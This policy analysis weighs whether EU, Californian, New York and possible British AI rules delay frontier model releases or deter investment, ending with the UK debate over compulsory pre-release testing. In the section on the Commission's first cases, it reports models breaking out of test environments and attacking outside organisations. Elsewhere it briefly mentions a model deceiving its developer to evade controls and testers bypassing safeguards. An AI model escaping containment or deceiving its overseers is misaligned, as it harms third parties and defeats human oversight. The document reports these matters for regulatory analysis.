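The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, while Britain was still a member, and Britain kept very similar rules after leaving. Companies need a lawful reason to use information about identifiable people, who can ask to see, correct or erase it. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. The GDPR covers companies based in the EU and foreign companies that serve people there, so it applies to American developers largely when they supply products to the EU. The GDPR matters to AI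 developers because the text and pictures they use to train models contain a lot of personal information.

### 375 releases by four companies

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI paper, lists 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses the US launch as the baseline and identifies models that were released later in the EU or UK, or never released there. The headline figures count a model released two months late the same as one never released.

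| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number of releases | 41 | 26 |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the top-ranked model | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The study's total is 68 cases, which fits these percentages if each market counts separately:

(375 × 0.11) + (375 × 0.07) = 41.25 + 26.25 = 67.5

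The small difference comes from rounding. A model that missed both markets counts as two cases, so the 68 cases may involve not many more than 40 models. Counting each market separately, the companies made 682 of 750 possible on-time launches, or 91%.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays mainly to regulation, though other causes may have contributed. Nine seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The researchers did not assign a main cause to the other three.

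Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, especially for the use of personal data in training. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models, probably because faces and voices can identify people.

The most reassuring finding for Britain concerns the models that ranked top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what language models can do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but no other model has led for much more than three months. A 71-day delay could therefore last for most of a model's time at the top. Even with Claude 3 Opus, only the web app was late, and European programmers could build the model into their own software from the day of the American launch.

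Delays also became less common over time. The researchers suggest this was because the companies had turned from research laboratories into businesses with legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had explained how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market, but they made several other models, including GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, available only to selected organisations.

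### Meta's withheld models

Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases, so the combined rate for the other three companies must be lower than 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK.

The French AI news site ActuIA reports that Meta suspended the European launch of its multimodal Llama 3 models, which work with more than text, rather than face the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law for large platforms) at once. Meta later released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after they reached the United States.

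Meta may have had less to lose from holding a model back than OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have lost paying customers. It let people download Llama for free, so it lost few sales. Meta also runs social networks full of Europeans' photographs and posts, which makes the use of personal data in training particularly sensitive for it.

### Why Britain had fewer delays

The EU and Britain have broadly similar data protection laws, so the wording can't explain much of the difference between 11% and 7%. GovAI's researchers think the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to training and running language models.

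Italy's data protection authority said that OpenAI had unlawfully collected personal data and had no system for checking users' ages, as Kikuchi (2024) recounts in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for a time in 2023, until OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified" the issues. The authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024. In early 2026 a court in Rome overturned the fine because Ireland's regulator had taken over responsibility for OpenAI in February 2024, ActuIA reports. The court did not settle whether OpenAI's use of the data was lawful, so other developers still could not use the case as a guide after three years of proceedings.

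Britain has a single data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), so companies do not face this kind of dispute over which authority is in charge. The ICO does take action against AI companies. According to the lawyers Heywood and Znaty, it opened an investigation on 3 February 2026 after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. GovAI's study of four companies did not include Grok's developer.

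Language might explain part of the gap of about 15 cases, since a model that works well in English is ready for Britain before it is ready for Poland. But regulation was the main cause in all but nine of the 68 cases. Market size should have favoured the EU, because a company loses more sales by staying out of the EU than by staying out of Britain.

Some delays in Britain may have had little to do with British rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI left out both the EU and the UK when it launched Sora, its video generator, in late 2024. A company that plans a single European launch may keep British users waiting while it deals with regulators in Dublin or Rome. The British government could not prevent that kind of delay by relaxing its own rules.

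### What the study could miss

Outsiders rarely know why a company delayed a product, and a company may blame a law rather than admit that its model was not ready. Many European policymakers suspect that American companies hold products back to make a political point against EU rules, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. If they are right, the figure of 56 cases partly reflects the companies' lobbying. The figure could also be too low, because a company in talks with a regulator might avoid mentioning the law in public. OpenAI blamed regulation and energy costs for its pause of Stargate UK, and its reasons are just as hard to judge from its statements.

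A count of language models also leaves out many of the products that people notice, so Europeans waited for more AI products than the 11% suggests. Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, in the United States in May 2024. TechRepublic reports that they reached the EU nine months later, at first in only eight member states. Apple's AI features also arrived late in the EU.

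A count of delays does not show whether they did any good. The consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb told TechRepublic that developers should make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy. If a company used the extra months to fix a real problem, the delay was partly a benefit of the law. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design and apply AI rules.

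The study's period matters most for its findings on safety rules. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers.

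### The GDPR and venture capital

Economists have also studied whether the GDPR drove away investment. The best-known estimates concern venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. The EU figures include Britain because the GDPR applied there too.

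The economists used difference-in-differences, a method that assumes European and American deals would have followed similar trends without the GDPR. The two had moved closely together until May 2018, which supports the assumption. They estimated that the number of weekly deals in the EU then fell by 17.6% relative to the United States. A different statistical model applied to the same data gave a fall of 9%.

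Relative figures like these need careful reading. Suppose that each side had 100 deals a week before the law, and that investors then moved five of them from Europe to America:

95 ÷ 105 = 0.905

The method would give an estimated fall of 9.5%, although Europe had lost only 5% of its deals. The economists acknowledged that money moving to America could have inflated their estimate.

The researchers later extended the data back to January 2014 and forward to April 2019, and found that monthly deals fell by 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). A comparison with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, gave similar results, so a shift of money to America is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Companies up to three years old and those that relied heavily on data lost more. Some of the effect was already wearing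 off six months after the law took effect. Investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50%, according to IAPP's *Academic report*.

ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, later wrote that venture capital investment in European technology firms had fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the GDPR, and cited this alongside a funding gap for 2015 to 2024. The original 26% estimate was for the number of deals rather than the amount of money, and covered less than a year under the law.

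As Johnson (2023) points out in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, it is also hard to find a group of companies that the GDPR did not affect. Many American start-ups have European users and had to comply too. If that also deterred their investors, comparing Europe with America would understate the damage. Most, but not all, of the studies Johnson reviews find harm to firms.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors led 21% fewer deals in the EU after May 2018, relative to deals in the United States, and that the amounts invested fell by 13%. The declines for European investors were smaller and not statistically significant. American investors more often joined deals led by a European investor, presumably because a local partner could better judge the legal risk. According to NBER's *Privacy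 Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), the economists estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year, and the decline in American investment eased over time.

A revised version of that paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection that Europe might have become less attractive for reasons unrelated to privacy. It also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, on both sides of the Atlantic. A general slump in Europe should have hurt both kinds of industry. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% in relative terms. This makes it fairly likely that the GDPR reduced American investment in European start-ups, at least for a while.

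### Why start-ups are a weak guide to data centres

The median deal in the 2018 paper's European data was worth $1.42 million, while Microsoft's pledge to Britain averages £5.5 billion a year. A start-up with ten employees may have to spend much of its money on lawyers before it sells anything, but Microsoft can spread the cost of the same legal work over hundreds of millions of customers.

Large companies may even gain from a law that burdens their smaller competitors more. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, describes evidence that technology giants gained market share in online advertising and website analytics after the GDPR, while smaller firms found it harder to compete.

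Someone who backs a start-up with one product can lose their whole investment if a regulator rules that the product is illegal, whereas the owner of a data centre can rent it to another customer or use it for another model. A company that continues to serve European users must obey the GDPR wherever it builds its data centres.

Two years after the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data on average than American ones and had cut their computing by 15% relative to them, according to the newsletter Silicon Continent. If customers need less computing, companies have less reason to build data centres. But the AI boom has since greatly increased demand for computing. Britain had a data protection law much like the GDPR in September 2025, when American companies made most of the £31 billion of investment pledges. The law may have reduced the total, but it did not prevent these pledges.

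### Lessons for a safety law

Companies sometimes held models back from even the large EU market because of the GDPR, so the worry about model access is hard to dismiss. Such delays were less common in Britain under similar law, which suggests that a government can avoid some of them through how it enforces a rule and by explaining early what companies must do. For the AI clause in the cybersecurity bill, that would mean publishing clear guidance before the duties begin.

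Enforcement can also change a law's effects long after it comes into force. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) reports that weekly visits to 6,387 websites were down by about 5% three months after the GDPR took effect and 10% after 18 months. The decline grew with enforcement rather than with the compliance deadline. If no model releases were delayed in the first months of a British safety law, that would therefore be weak evidence that the law was harmless.

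The 7% is a poor forecast for a frontier safety law, because data protection law applies to almost every model, while a frontier safety law would apply only to the few most capable ones. Britain's record has so far been best for these models, and delays to them would also harm it most.

If a regulator objects to the personal data in a model, the developer may have to retrain the model or argue for months about whether the training was lawful. Safety rules that require developers to publish a safety policy or report incidents need not delay a release, though compulsory testing before release could.

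Britain's smaller market is another reason for caution. When companies adapted their models to the GDPR, they gained access to the whole EU, and much of the same work helped them comply with British law. Complying with a safety duty that existed only in Britain would give a developer access to a much smaller market, so it might be quicker to leave Britain out of a release.

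## Frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier models, so a British safety duty could resemble existing ones. All three laws require developers to be open about how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents. They also provide some evidence on whether such duties drive companies away, but it may not fully apply to Britain because the EU is a much larger market and California is home to most of the companies.

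### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Much of it concerns uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one part covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of those "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations meets this test.

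For a sense of scale, suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which does 400 trillion useful operations a second:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 400 trillion) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can therefore also designate a model trained with less computing.

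Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer must also meet lighter duties on documentation and copyright, which apply to smaller general-purpose models too.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in July 2026 that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The Act lets a company carry out the evaluation itself and release the model without the Commission's permission.

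The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give companies until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began. The Commission can now demand information and access to models, restrict a model's sale in the EU, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

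The Act is a rule on supply, so a company cannot avoid the duties by keeping its data centres out of Europe.

### Who signed the code of practice

Article 55 leaves many details undefined, such as what counts as an adequate evaluation, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice. Companies can show that they are obeying the Act by following the code. Those that do not sign it must still obey the Act and prove this in another way.

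The experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that this was apparently because participants wanted more time to comment, and that some observers thought the AI Office also wanted to find out whether the big developers would sign. The code appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties began.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

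Meta's refusal shows that even the EU cannot count on every large American developer to cooperate. But the document Meta refused to sign was voluntary, and Meta remained subject to the law and kept its European customers.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thought large companies could mostly manage the heaviest requirements in the code's second draft (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The final version calls for outside evaluation of models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators, according to CSIS.

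### The Commission's first cases

The first companies to face the Commission's new powers were American. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on a Euronews report, that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the recipients.

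In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Rules on supplying models often leave this gap, because harm can happen before release.

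The AI Office may also lack the staff to handle several complicated cases at once. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

These cases should be a better test of how American companies respond to the Act than the previous year was, because the Commission could not fine anyone then. The GovAI study, which ended before enforcement started, found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed model releases.

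### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's legislature first passed a much stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered it too burdensome at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

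A year later he signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". The law relies mainly on requiring developers to publish information. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the most significant duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

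These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not punish employees who warn about serious dangers. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators. Those changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They brought the act closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's, and its maximum penalties have fallen by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million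 for later ones.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect models | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
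| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

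The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 600 violations to collect as much.

The laws also cover different dangers. California's and New York's address catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's also covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. New York's law counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as an incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

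As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above California's computing threshold and around 15 more were between the European and Californian thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they use.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national policy instead of state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In January 2026, on Trump's orders, the attorney general set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026).

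In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. This was the only state law that Trump's executive order had named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this seemed to be the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down.

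Members of Congress have proposed replacing the state laws on frontier models with national rules:

- In June two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
- In July Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards.
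- In September senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in court. The senators had not published a text (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The last two would go further than SB 53 in some respects. Many American politicians therefore object more to having many different state laws than to safety rules. Washington would find it harder to call a British frontier law discriminatory if Congress had passed a similar one, though Washington's other complaints about British technology policy show that it can hold foreign rules to a different standard.

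### Did companies leave California?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive AI companies out of California. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation.

Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill would apply to companies that did business in California wherever they were based. He also pointed out that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. His first point is stronger, because a company that left California but kept customers there would still be subject to the bill.

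Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can know what companies would have done under it. But OpenAI leased another large building in San Francisco later in 2024, so any pause in its expansion was short. Elon Musk announced that year that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but he gave a different Californian law as his reason and supported SB 1047.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have kept their headquarters in the state, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind's leadership moved towards California from the UK, which has no frontier AI law. SB 53 was not the reason for the move, but it did not deter Google.

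This is good evidence that a disclosure law with modest penalties does not cause many developers to leave. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a law as burdensome as SB 1047. It also provides little evidence about data centres, because developers already built many of their largest ones in states with cheaper power and more land, such as Texas and Tennessee.

### US investment in the EU and Britain

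American companies announced large investments in EU countries both before and after the AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024. The table lists some of the biggest announced by the end of 2025, using the companies' own figures.

| When announced | EU countries | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to July 2024, before the Act took effect | Amazon: €15.7 billion in Spain, €8.8 billion in Germany. Microsoft: €4 billion in France, €3.2 billion in Germany | Microsoft: £2.5 billion. CoreWeave: £1 billion. Google: $1 billion |
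| August 2024 to July 2025, before the duties on models began | Microsoft: €4.3 billion in Italy. Oracle: $3 billion in Germany and the Netherlands | Amazon: £8 billion. Oracle: $5 billion |
| August to December 2025, with the duties in force | Microsoft: $10 billion in Portugal. Google: €5.5 billion in Germany, €5 billion in Belgium | The £31 billion package, including Microsoft's £22 billion and Google's £5 billion |

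In the last row, the three European commitments total about £17 billion, a little over half of the British package, although the EU has more than six times as many people. But the infrastructure part of the British package, roughly £14 billion to £19 billion, is about the same as the European total, and Microsoft has since left the Loughton project.

AI companies also kept opening offices in the EU. OpenAI announced one in Munich in February 2025, and Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich that November, three months after the duties on models began. Both companies have larger plans for London, but it already had more of the researchers they wanted.

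These figures show that the Act did not stop American companies from investing in the EU, but not whether they would have invested more without it.

The main difficulty is choosing which date counts as "before" the Act. EU negotiators agreed on its main terms in December 2023, so Amazon and Microsoft already knew roughly what it would require when they made their large pledges in the first half of 2024. Spending on AI was also growing very quickly everywhere, so investment in the EU could have risen after the Act even if the Act had discouraged some of it.

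The sums are not comparable either. The EU total is about €32 billion in the first row and about €19 billion in the last, but Amazon's Spanish pledge runs to 2033 and the last row covers only five months. Companies also time their announcements for political reasons. They announced the British package on the eve of Trump's state visit.

Britain is also an imperfect control group. It had no AI Act, but its government was promising a frontier AI law for much of this period. Its electricity prices, planning rules and waits for grid connections also differed from those in Spain or Portugal, and these probably matter more to data centre owners than a duty to evaluate models. Since the Act regulates the supply of AI, there is little reason to expect it to affect data centre figures.

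A more useful comparison would be between companies that develop frontier models and companies that only rent out computing power, in both the EU and Britain, before and after the duties began. If the Act deterred investment, the developers should have cut their investment in the EU more than the computing companies did. There are probably too few frontier developers for a reliable result.

### What it costs to comply

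The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed published estimate of compliance costs, between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model. The percentage falls as models get bigger because paperwork costs about the same for a large model as for a small one.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate has three parts:

€644,000 for internal evaluations + €410,000 for external evaluations + €360,000 for documentation and quality management = about €1.4 million

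The first figure assumes five extra people on San Francisco salaries for a little over five months. The second allows for the model failing its first outside evaluation and needing another.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to present them as cheap. Its percentages also look small partly because it counted the full price of the chips as an investment in one model, although a company can reuse them for the next. However, it based its figures on a draft it considered stricter than the other proposals then under discussion.

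It is fairer to compare the €1.4 million with the cost of training alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model in 2026, and $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. Even if training costs only $200 million, €1.4 million is less than 1% of that.

Critics of regulation have not produced a much larger cost estimate for frontier models. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take a developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $840,000. Rinehart got these estimates by asking several language models to read the bill and guess, which is not very reliable, and New York has since made the law less demanding.

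Some much higher cost estimates are for AI systems, such as a product that a company builds for a particular use, and not for frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, or cost as much as €400,000. Applying the 17% to a $500 million training run would give $85 million, far more than the duties could plausibly require in staff and paperwork.

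All these numbers could still be too low. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". For one Californian privacy rule, language models estimated 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, while the official estimate was 120. The table therefore also shows The Future Society's figure multiplied by five, and compares both figures with the extra cost of electricity for Stargate UK, assuming power costs 18p more per kilowatt-hour in Britain than in America.

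| Cost | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Complying with the stricter EU draft, one model | £1.2 million |
| The same, if the true cost is five times higher | £6 million |
| Rinehart's highest estimate for New York, first year | £0.6 million |
| Extra electricity for 8,000 chips in Britain | £27 million a year |
| Extra electricity for 31,000 chips in Britain | £106 million a year |

A developer that released ten frontier models a year would pay about £12 million at the original estimate, less than half of the smaller electricity bill. At five times the estimate, it would pay about £60 million, which is more than the smaller bill but less than the larger one. It would probably not need to pay that much, because much of the work for one model carries over to the next.

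OpenAI can avoid the extra cost of British electricity by putting its chips in Norway, but it can't avoid the cost of the AI Act that way, so only the electricity cost is a reason to build outside Britain.

These estimates leave out the costs that worry developers most: a delayed release, a dispute with a regulator, and the security needed to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. The EU's code says that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", as quoted in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. But not all of this cost should be attributed to the law, because a company with a dangerous model ought to be spending much of the money anyway.

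### What a British version would add

The experience of the EU and California could make a British law look safer than it is. A developer that left the EU would lose access to about 450 million people, compared with about 69 million in Britain. A developer that left California would have to persuade thousands of employees to move. American companies might therefore accept a duty in either place but hold a model back from Britain if it imposed the same one.

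South Korea is closer to Britain in size. Its parliament passed an AI law in December 2024, with safety duties for the largest models from January 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI opened an office in Seoul and Amazon promised to invest at least $5 billion more in the country by 2031. Britain could not count on similar investment, because South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI companies need and its government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

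The size of the market matters less if a law adds little work. By 2027 the large American developers will already have to publish safety frameworks for California and New York, and evaluate their models for the EU. If Britain copied the Californian thresholds and accepted the same documents, a developer that needed two more compliance staff, at £200,000 a year each, would pay an extra £400,000 a year. That is about 1.5% of the electricity cost gap for 8,000 chips, and a developer that earned even £100 million a year in Britain would have no good reason to leave because of it.

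New York started with its own thresholds and much larger penalties, then moved closer to California's law, SB 53, before its own took effect. Britain could follow that example and go further by treating a framework that complies with SB 53 as compliant with British law.

Small differences in Britain's rules could still cancel much of the saving. A company that discovers a serious incident may have 24 hours, 72 hours or up to 15 days to report it, depending on the jurisdiction and the harm. If Britain set a 48-hour deadline and its own definition of an incident, the company's lawyers would have to make another decision during an emergency. Britain could avoid this by accepting a copy of whatever the company sent to California or the EU.

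A copied law would also have limited benefits for Britain, because anyone in London can already read the frameworks that companies publish for California. Mainly, British officials would receive incident reports directly, and a company could not drop its commitments to Britain when a competitor did. The law would not give AISI a right to test models before release, because neither California nor New York requires companies to allow this.

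The low cost also depends on the other laws surviving. If Congress replaced the state laws with lighter rules, a British law modelled on SB 53 would require more than American law did. Companies would still have to do much of the same work to comply with EU law, but Britain would become a more obvious target for complaints from Washington. A British law that let ministers recognise other countries' rules, and update which ones they recognised as those rules changed, would be easier to keep consistent with them than one that copied California's word for word.

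## The argument over compulsory testing before release

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing of frontier models before release should not become a legal duty. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), had told a conference in Doha that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before selling them. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She wanted testing to become normal practice, which would not necessarily require a law, so she did not directly contradict Reynolds. But two parliamentary committees had asked for legislation that autumn, and Reynolds was rejecting their request.

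### What the duty would involve

Under the simplest version of compulsory testing, a developer could not offer a new frontier model to users in Britain until AISI had tested it. Because the rule would apply to supply, it would cover a model trained in Texas if the developer offered it in Britain.

The proposal leaves open whether AISI or a minister could block a release after a bad result, which would make the test a form of licensing. It also sets no deadline for completing the test, so a shortage of testers could keep a harmless model off the market.

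Suppose the law gave AISI 21 days to test a model, after which the developer could release it whatever the result. Any delay to the British release would depend mostly on when the developer shared the model. A developer that handed it over three weeks before the American launch could release it in Britain on the same day. If the developer waited until launch day, British users would get the model three weeks late, which is about a quarter of the roughly three months that a leading model tends to stay ahead. Three weeks is enough for useful testing, since AISI needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

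### The government's case

Reynolds's main worry was that a legal step could lose Britain "access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). This is a security argument as well as an economic one. AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and attackers will probably get similar tools eventually. British banks and hospitals need equally good models to find the flaws in their software first. If a law kept the best models out of Britain for a few months, the country would be less safe, even though those models are dangerous, because it would face the same attacks with worse defences.

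Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. No American official is known to have publicly threatened this, but the White House had already interrupted that access in September. It was restored only recently, so ministers have reason to avoid putting it at risk.

Reynolds doubted that a law would achieve much in return. Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and he thought having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. A British testing duty would not stop an American company from training its next model, or a criminal abroad from using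 that model against a British hospital.

A statute could also become outdated quickly. Parliament can take a year or more to pass an act, and by then the models it describes may be several generations old. Supporters of legislation acknowledge this problem, and one of the committees that called for new laws said regulation would have to become more flexible.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in September that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences because testing was not enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Repairing weak software, for example, helps against every model, including those that nobody submits for testing.

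Another of Narayan's arguments is much weaker. At the Labour conference that autumn, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the position. Copyright owners can sue a developer, but that is not a ban, and the argument does not apply to models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened there.

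Narayan was more cautious in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, saying the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Reynolds sounded firmer ten weeks later, but the government has not formally ruled out a law.

### Burnham's international alternative

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, agrees with the critics on many points. In his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly, in September 2026, he said that decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance" and that elected governments should make them. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Burnham plans to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

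By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has not ruled out introducing British protections before the negotiations finish. He would like other countries to act first, but has not promised to wait for them.

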